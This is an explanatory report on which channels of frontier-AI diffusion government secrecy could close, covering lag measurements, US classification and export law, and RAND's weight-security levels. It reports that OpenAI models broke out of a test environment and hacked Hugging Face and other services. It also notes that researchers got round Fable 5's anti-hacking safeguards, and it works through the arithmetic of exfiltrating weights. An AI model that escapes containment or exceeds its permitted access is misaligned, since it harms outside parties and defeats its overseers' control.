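# Which routes of AI diffusion secrecy could close, and which it could not

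## Diffusion channels, leads and what secrecy acts on

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the best of its time. A handful of companies build such models, and other developers reach the same level some months later. They catch up partly through their own work and partly through diffusion, in which capability passes from one developer to another through a stolen file, a conversation, a published paper or a researcher who changes jobs. Each such route is a diffusion channel.

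The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted information about their design and production to cleared people who needed it for their work, and set criminal penalties for violations. This kind of restriction, which governments call classification, is the strictest form of secrecy. A company that keeps its methods to itself practises a milder form. The Soviet Union still tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test, with help from spies inside the American project.

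Which routes to rivals would have closed if a government had classified frontier AI work as the United States classified the atomic bomb? Even setting aside for now a government's legal powers over private laboratories, the comparison is imperfect, because AI developers sell access to their models, whereas nobody outside the government could buy the use of an atomic bomb. The developers' customers, some of them rivals, see what the models can do and keep the answers.

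### What goes into a frontier model and what comes out

Developers build frontier models from compute, data, algorithmic insights and the work of skilled people.

Compute is the computing work available for training, experiments and running models. Developers vary widely in how much they have. In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the AI research institute Epoch AI. Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, and a smaller part goes to the final training run that produces the model.

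Data means the text, code and other examples a model learns from, some of them written by other models. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, such as the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. People find these insights, and good people are expensive. Epoch AI puts a junior research scientist's yearly pay at around $350,000 at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

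Researchers use compute to run experiments, the experiments produce insights, and a good insight lets researchers achieve more with the same compute (the compute-equivalent gain measures how much more). A rival that receives an insight from outside therefore does not have to run the experiments that produced it, but it has to run others of its own. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copied knowledge has not replaced their own research.

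Training produces the model weights, a file of learned numbers that, together with the code to run it, makes up the finished model. Everyday use then produces billions of outputs. The developer may publish papers about how it built the model, and benchmark scores, demonstrations and customers' experience show the public what the model can do.

Secrecy restricts only information, so it can affect only some of the ways a rival catches up. A developer can guard its weights, techniques and papers, but it can keep its models' outputs from rivals only by choosing its customers carefully or by not selling at all. Secrecy can't limit a rival's supply of chips, though export controls can. It also can't stop a rival from discovering the same insight independently.

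### The channels

Six channels matter for the question, and very different things pass along them:

- Theft of model weights moves a file, and whoever holds the file needs only suitable hardware and code to run the finished model.
- Distillation, in the loose sense current in the industry, moves answers: a rival collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains its own model on them.
- A leak of algorithmic insights moves a technique, which the rival must then build into its own training.
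- A researcher who changes employers brings a person's know-how, including tacit knowledge, the kind that people use but have not written down.
- A published paper moves a technique too, but openly, to every rival at once and by the developer's own choice.
- The demonstration that a capability exists moves one fact: somebody has done it, so it can be done.

A developer can also release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. This section doesn't list such releases as a separate channel, because the developer has chosen not to keep the weights secret. However, open-weight models supply most of the evidence on how far the followers are behind.

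Weights and insights need quite different protection. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an insight, unlike weights, generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact. Pieces of it sit in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. A few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away.

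The fact that something is possible can spread even when the method stays secret. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, publicly confirmed that his company had been briefed and that the matter was "a big deal", but gave no details. A rival laboratory reading this would have learned that AI-assisted cryptanalysis was worth a research team, though not how to repeat the work.

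In general, the less a channel carries, the more the receiver has to supply. Someone with stolen weights can skip training, while someone who knows only that a capability is possible still needs the compute, data, people and technique to build it. Smaller pieces of information are also harder to keep secret. A company can restrict access to a very large file and monitor for attempts to copy it out, but it can't sell a product without revealing that the product works.

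### Three tests for secrecy

For every channel, the questions are whether secrecy can stop it or only delay it, and what the secret-keeper gives up by trying.

Stopping a channel means that nothing useful passes through it for as long as the secret holds. This is at least conceivable for a file. It is much harder for a technique, because others could still discover it independently even if the people who know it were perfectly guarded. In that case, secrecy can at most delay the technique's spread.

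The value of a delay depends on how people use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before similar attacking skill becomes available to everyone without safeguards. A six-month delay is nearly useless to a defender who needs two years to make those repairs.

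Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for insights. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary company security. The top two, which they match to highly capable state attackers, could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting of staff, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation. A laboratory working under such rules would probably do its research more slowly and so lose part of the lead that secrecy protects.

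A developer that protects a model's answers by withholding the model from sale also loses income. Epoch AI notes that the developers with the most compute also copy from those with less, and still follow the academic literature. If everyone else responds to secrecy with secrecy, the leader loses those sources of knowledge too.

### Lead and lag

A lead is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching the same level. The same interval is the second developer's lag. Both are measured in time, unlike the gap in scores between two models on a given day.

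The standard measurement compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, up from three months in the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

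The four-month figure uses a generous rule, under which an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled versions of the data. If it has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart. Frontier scores rise in jumps, so points do not convert consistently into months.

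*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a more recent and shorter lag, using a different index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as the best open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the Anthropic model. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag normally falls when a better open-weight model is released and then grows daily until the next one, so an average over months will be higher than the lag on a release day.

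Lags also vary by field. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In October, Barry reported for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

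| Measurement | Capability | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days (64 at release) |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
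| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The two cyber figures from 2026 do not show that the gap widened between July and October, because the tests differ.

Most of the known errors in the general figures make the lag look too short. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder for public benchmarks, and Epoch AI cites evidence that these models do worse on private ones. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and Raschka likewise cautions that a laboratory may have reached a score privately well before the date from which the lag is measured. This is a serious gap in the data for a question about secrecy, because outsiders cannot measure the lead that a secretive developer cares most about. One error makes the lag look too long. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

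A model that trails by a few months can also be much less capable. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its July figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

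### Why a lag cannot show which channel did the work

A four-month lag results from all the diffusion channels together, the rival's own inventions and the difference in compute, so it does not measure the speed of diffusion alone.

Some simple arithmetic makes the difficulty plain. Let the leader's effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the efficiency of its techniques) grow by a factor *g* each year. Let a rival have *r* times less raw compute, and let *c* be the factor by which everything it copies or invents makes its compute more efficient than the leader's. The rival's lag *L*, in years, then satisfies

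$$g^{L} = \frac{r}{c}$$

For illustration, if *g* is 10, a lag of four months gives *r*/*c* ≈ 2.2. That ratio fits both a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and a 4.6-fold efficiency gain, and a rival with a little under half the leader's compute and no efficiency gain. The lag determines only the ratio, and even knowing *c* exactly would not show how much of it came from papers, answers, leaks or new hires.

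Epoch AI tries to estimate the terms from other evidence. It takes a tenfold compute gap as typical, guesses that training on a stronger model's answers narrows the gap several times over, and doubts that copied techniques favour the followers much, since the leaders copy too. On this view, compute matters most, and the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited, which is reasonable because a steady flow through the diffusion channels would also help to keep the lag steady.

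Computing capacity alone does not explain how developers rank. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's count, compared with 93 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Amazon owns far more computing capacity than Moonshot. However, a developer may use only part of its capacity for any one model. The measured open-weight lag also depends on which developers choose to publish weights. If a strong developer stops publishing them, the lag can grow with no change in what its engineers know.

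Release dates give slight evidence of whether a lab copied a rival's newest model or worked in parallel. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run, even for a rival that understood a released model's innovations at once. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 have practically equal scores in Epoch AI's data and came out 23 days apart, in November and December 2025, so OpenAI can hardly have trained its model from scratch in response. The 64 days between Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also leave little room for a full run, though Moonshot AI could have used a rival's answers in the last stages of training or drawn on earlier models. Very short lags point to parallel work on shared knowledge, which secrecy about the newest model would come too late to prevent.

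A cleaner test would require one channel to close while everything else stayed the same, which is not the case in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes both tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and stronger defences at Anthropic against the harvesting of its models' answers. It suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, but does not show how that figure was estimated. If the lag grows in 2027, scarce chips, guarded answers or both could be the cause, and the size of the lag will not be enough to separate their effects.

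## What a government can classify in a private laboratory

American frontier laboratories mostly pay for their own research, which limits what the government can classify. It can ordinarily classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a statute makes facts about their design secret no matter who works them out. Other laws cover patent applications, exports and stolen trade secrets, but none of them lets an official classify a laboratory's new training technique simply because it is powerful.

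### Classification by executive order

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, sets the ordinary rules for classification. An authorised official may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Basic research may not be classified unless it clearly relates to national security. The order was still in force in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists no change to it among the instructions to agencies in President Trump's AI order of June 2026.

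Suppose a laboratory uses its investors' money to discover how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute. Officials can't classify the discovery, even if it matters a great deal to national security. The government did not make it or pay for it, and no agency has the authority to regulate access to it, which is what the order means by "control". Officials could have classified the same discovery if the laboratory had made it under a defence research contract.

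The order also sets no criminal penalties. Those come from statutes, mainly the Espionage Act. People with clearances sign agreements to protect what they learn.

### Nuclear secrets and the *Progressive* case

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until the government declassifies it. The term covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. In 2001 the Energy Department used the act to classify SILEX, an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers.

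An AI model that gave correct, detailed instructions for building a nuclear weapon could produce Restricted Data, so its developer has a legal reason to prevent that. The technique that made the model capable of this would not be Restricted Data, because it concerns machine learning rather than weapons.

*United States v. The Progressive* (1979) shows how far even this law can go. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from open literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that his article was still Restricted Data, and that March a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from printing it. The judge feared that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not think readers could build one from the article alone.

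The ban lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected public material on the bomb, described much of the same design. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had meanwhile found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos.

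No appeals court decided whether Congress may classify conclusions that a private citizen reaches independently. The publication ban applied to only one magazine, and it became pointless once someone outside the case had pieced together the same public facts.

### Patents, published research and trade secrets

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to purely private work, but only through the patent system. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it. Violators risk up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation.

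George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in April 1978 after he applied for a patent on a cipher device. The order forbade him to discuss his invention. His university protested, the press covered the dispute, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication and remain free to ignore its advice. Davida, who was a member of the group, dissented from the recommendation.

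A frontier laboratory can avoid secrecy orders by not applying for patents on its best techniques. It loses little by doing so, because a patent would require it to publish them.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), from 1985, dealt with universities more generally. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and set a policy of leaving those results unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded work of this kind, the government was to use classification rather than a looser restriction. The directive is a policy, not a statute, so a president can replace it. It also expressly excludes proprietary research and industrial development, which make up most of what a frontier laboratory does, so it does not protect a laboratory that keeps its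 methods to itself.

What it gets is trade-secret law, which is secrecy at the owner's choice. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over stolen information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the company took reasonable steps to protect it. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 adds up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Both leave a rival free to discover the same thing independently or to work it out by reverse engineering. The owner is free too. If a laboratory decides to publish its best technique, trade-secret law gives the government no means of stopping it. (Whether a laboratory can stop its researchers from joining a rival is mostly a matter of state employment law.)

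### Exports, including exports at home

Export controls come closest to a general power over private technology. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or technology abroad. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, this also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. US permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

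Deemed export rules matter a great deal to laboratories that hire internationally. If BIS put a training technique on its list, a laboratory might need licences before some of its foreign researchers could work on it, but Americans could still see all of it without a clearance.

The regulations also exempt published information and fundamental research that its authors intend to publish. A laboratory can therefore post a technique online without a licence, although explaining it privately to an engineer in Beijing could require one if the technique were on the list. Because the system is meant to regulate transactions rather than keep knowledge secret, it leaves a large gap for a government that wants to slow diffusion.

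In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added model weights to the export control list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Weights that anyone could download were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

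The rule would have limited where a developer could keep its own weights. Its licensing requirements could do little directly to prevent theft, but they set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier countries. The rule did not cover the techniques used to develop those models.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to withdraw it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it 18 months later through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly restricts renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)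 confirms that the new rule deletes both 4E091 and the provision on weights produced abroad. These deletions left the United States without a general control on weights.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

BIS can also act against a single company by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent such a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. It required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, together with a section of the export regulations that otherwise covers military and intelligence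 users.

Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that other public models could already do what the researchers had shown. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the restriction. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction after nineteen days. In return, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations.

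Like classification, the order let the government decide who could have access to a private company's work. But it sorted people by nationality rather than by clearance or need to know, and it restricted the use of two finished models. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to the models but kept whatever they knew about building them. For nineteen days the order did close one diffusion channel, because a rival could not collect answers from a model that nobody could use, but Anthropic also lost every customer of both models.

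According to a legal note on Mondaq, other companies might also make a deemed export if their foreign employees used a controlled model, even indirectly through software that passed on their requests.

The legal basis for such an order is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Someone who queries a model over the internet likewise receives only its answers, so a company that fought the order could argue that it had exported nothing. Anthropic's case ended in a private agreement, which left that argument unresolved.

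### The framework nobody has published

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. A model that crosses the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the model is released to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as voluntary and short of formal licensing. Under one of its clauses, the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models.

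The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, it was still unknown in October which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents a developer from sharing models with foreign governments. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at an August briefing that open-weight models were exempt for the time being, but that they were considering a change.

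Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. His best evidence is that two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. These events suggest that a developer can expect trouble if it refuses such a request, but one request and one approval do not yet make a settled system. The Center for American Progress also openly opposes this administration.

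Even on Conner's reading, the government controls when a model is released and who gets it first, but the laboratory can still share or withhold its own experiments, code and papers. Only the government's test is classified, including the threshold a model has to cross. Executive Order 13526 covers that information in the ordinary way because the government produced it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can check the result.

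The limits are less clear for information that developers share with the government. Developers who take part in the framework may have to answer questions about their models' architecture and training data. The government can classify its own reports on what it learns, and possibly its copies of the developers' material. That would bind its officials and contractors, but it would not ordinarily stop a laboratory from using or publishing its own originals. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't rule out that participants have also signed confidentiality agreements, but these would be contracts with the government, not classification of private research.

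The framework does little to limit diffusion. A rival that trains on a model's answers may have to wait up to 30 days longer to get them. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### What would have to change

A government contract is the simplest route because it needs no new law. If an agency pays a laboratory to develop a technique, the result is information produced for the government, and the agency can classify it. The laboratory then needs cleared staff and approved premises for that work. A contract to supply a finished model, such as OpenAI's agreement to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems, does not by itself classify the methods the laboratory used to train its models with its own money.

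Laboratories can in principle decline research contracts, but the government has ways to penalize refusal. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, after a dispute over the company's contract for classified systems. The resulting litigation was still under way that summer. Such pressure might produce more contracts, but under each one the government could classify only the work it paid for.

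New legislation could go further and create an equivalent of Restricted Data for AI. The first difficulty would be defining what it covers. The Atomic Energy Act could name weapons and a few physical materials, and few people outside the nuclear industry had any use for the knowledge. A technique for training AI models, however, may improve a system that finds software flaws as much as one that answers customers' emails. A definition broad enough to cover such general techniques would also make much of the industry's ordinary engineering secret.

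Such a law would also face constitutional objections. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas. Algorithms and papers have a strong claim to the same protection, while weights have a weaker one because they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads. A law that kept weights secret would therefore probably be easier to defend than one that kept researchers from discussing a technique. A company forbidden to profit from its own methods might also demand compensation, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

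The bills before Congress in late 2026 would do none of this. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make NSA review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to hand over covered models and information about their training, and that the agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, but if a company offers a system to others, that system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

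Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could lead to more openness. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking it in November to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and the bills lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes them. The new majority has promised to investigate AI companies, and investigations also tend to make information public.

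If the government ran an AI project itself, employing the researchers and owning the computers, everything they produced would belong to the government, and Executive Order 13526 would be enough to classify it. But the order would not cover private laboratories outside the project, which could keep publishing, selling models and discovering the same techniques. The United States dealt with this problem in 1946 by combining secrecy about nuclear information with a government monopoly on producing the material for bombs. To do the same for AI, Congress would have to take over or close down companies that already have paying customers around the world.

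## Stolen model weights

A developer needs no new law to keep its weights secret, and it has strong commercial reasons to try. Weights are also the easiest of its secrets to guard. They form one very large file that only a limited set of machines has to hold. Hardly anyone has to read the file, because researchers and customers mostly send the model questions and read its answers.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is the most detailed public plan for guarding weights, and it explains why it concentrates on them. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, the design of its network, but not a trillion weights. Many colleagues also need to know the architecture to do their jobs. Much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never fully controlled it.

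Stealing weights also saves the whole cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

### The size of the file

Take a model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 terabytes. The time to copy them out is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

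$$t = \frac{10^{12} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{\text{bytes per second}}$$

At 1 gigabit a second, or 125 megabytes a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights takes about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could finish overnight. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the same copy takes about 23 days, even if the thief uses the full limit. A thief who could use only 1% of that limit without being noticed would need more than six years.

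Such a limit allows a lot of legitimate use, because answers are much smaller than weights. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 1 megabyte a second is about 250,000 tokens a second, or more than 20 billion a day.

In practice, the theft could take less than 23 days. A thief can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, with some loss of quality, and using four bits per number cuts the time to about six days. A developer that serves customers from ten data centres has a copy of the weights in each, so an intruder in all ten could take a tenth of the full-size file from each in a little over two days. Limits on network traffic also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and 2 terabytes fit on one small enough for a pocket.

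The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about these limits, with some calling them extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others calling them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first view for a model that only answers customers in text, but gives more support to the second where researchers regularly move large files.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

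RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It used the experts' opinions to score how likely different attackers were to succeed with each attack against an ordinary technology company. It sorted the attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop one class and all the weaker ones.

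| Attackers | Security level | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login |
| OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, logged access, outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Access only through copy-resistant software, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
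| OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | SL4 | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| OC5: the few top-priority operations of the strongest states | SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

OC4 and OC5 operations differ mostly in priority. According to RAND, the leading states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but attempt only a handful at OC5, using teams that study a single target.

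At level 5, all weights except the copies that serve customers sit on a network with no outside connection. No one has unsupervised access to them. The developer writes its own software or buys it from extremely reliable suppliers, is equally strict about hardware, and protects the whole system as the government protects Top Secret information. No one may plug in an outside device, even to repair something important.

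RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Much of the difficulty comes from the copies that serve customers, because they have to answer over the internet, and RAND considered it infeasible to protect such a model from the most capable attackers. Hardware that held the weights and let out only answers would help, but someone would first have to develop it. RAND suggested that the critical missing measures might take five years.

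The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but hardly agreed about the top ones. Some thought level 3 would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. The estimates for the upper levels are informed guesses, because nobody outside the intelligence agencies has much data on how often such operations succeed.

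RAND expects that a developer would need help from the national security community to reach level 5, so government secrecy could add the most protection there. Agencies can vet staff, test defences with methods that companies don't have, and threaten leakers with prison. That threat deters employees more than foreign hackers working for their own governments, so classification would mainly help against insiders, and technical isolation would have to protect against outsiders.

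### How well developers guard their weights

In 2025 the leading developers were probably near level 3. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most of them were finishing level 2 and moving firmly into level 3, though some were well below this and the most advanced might have parts of level 4. She stressed that the estimate was her own, because the real levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". She co-leads an industry task force that wants American laboratories to have the option of level 5 within three years.

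When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced protections against organised criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, including limits on outgoing traffic and a rule that two people must authorise access to weights. It did not claim protection against state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so the protection it claimed was roughly RAND's level 3.

OpenAI's public statements describe security measures rather than a security level. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a brief secondary account of a June 2026 document, the company calls for encrypting unreleased weights, having several people approve sensitive actions, and restricting outgoing connections. RAND places the first two of these measures within its first three levels. In August, after an incident in which its models hacked other companies,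 OpenAI wrote that it was tightening access to weights and creating more isolated test environments.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from raising the security of the environments where it trains and tests models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of projects had to wait until their systems moved to more secure environments. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but stronger isolation and tighter network limits also help keep out spies. Its experience is some of the best evidence that strict security slows a leader down, although the company has not published by how much.

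Level 5 would burden developers more. Thiergart argues that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that the strict compartmentalisation usual in secret government programmes would make research prohibitively slow. She leaves open whether a developer could keep serving a model at all at level 5.

In April 2026, a group of senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told a House committee that year that the United States could not safeguard its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to the Select Committee Democrats. His view agrees with RAND's judgement about OC5 attackers,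 but it is one witness's opinion, not a test result.

### When attackers have capable models too

RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some attacks might become much more feasible. By 2026, AI models had become good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI concluded that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be able to do the same.

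This could blur RAND's distinction between criminals and states. State attackers hold large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the makers don't yet know about. RAND gives this as a reason why level 4 needs four independent layers of defence instead of two. If a criminal group can find such flaws by running a model, it gains part of what used to set states apart, though the model doesn't give it recruited agents, tampered hardware or wiretaps.

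RAND defines level 3 by the attackers it stops, and those attackers have improved, so a developer that finished RAND's list of level 3 measures in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer be at level 3. It is hard to tell from public cases how much the attackers have improved. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays a report that investigators believe an AI-driven attack tool called ARTEX was used against an American intelligence network in November. The network was unclassified, and the breach did not touch classified systems. This is consistent with isolation working, but nobody has established publicly that the attackers tried to reach the classified systems.

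Defenders have capable models too, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. It is unknown whether a leading developer's head start with its own best model outweighs the attackers' gains.

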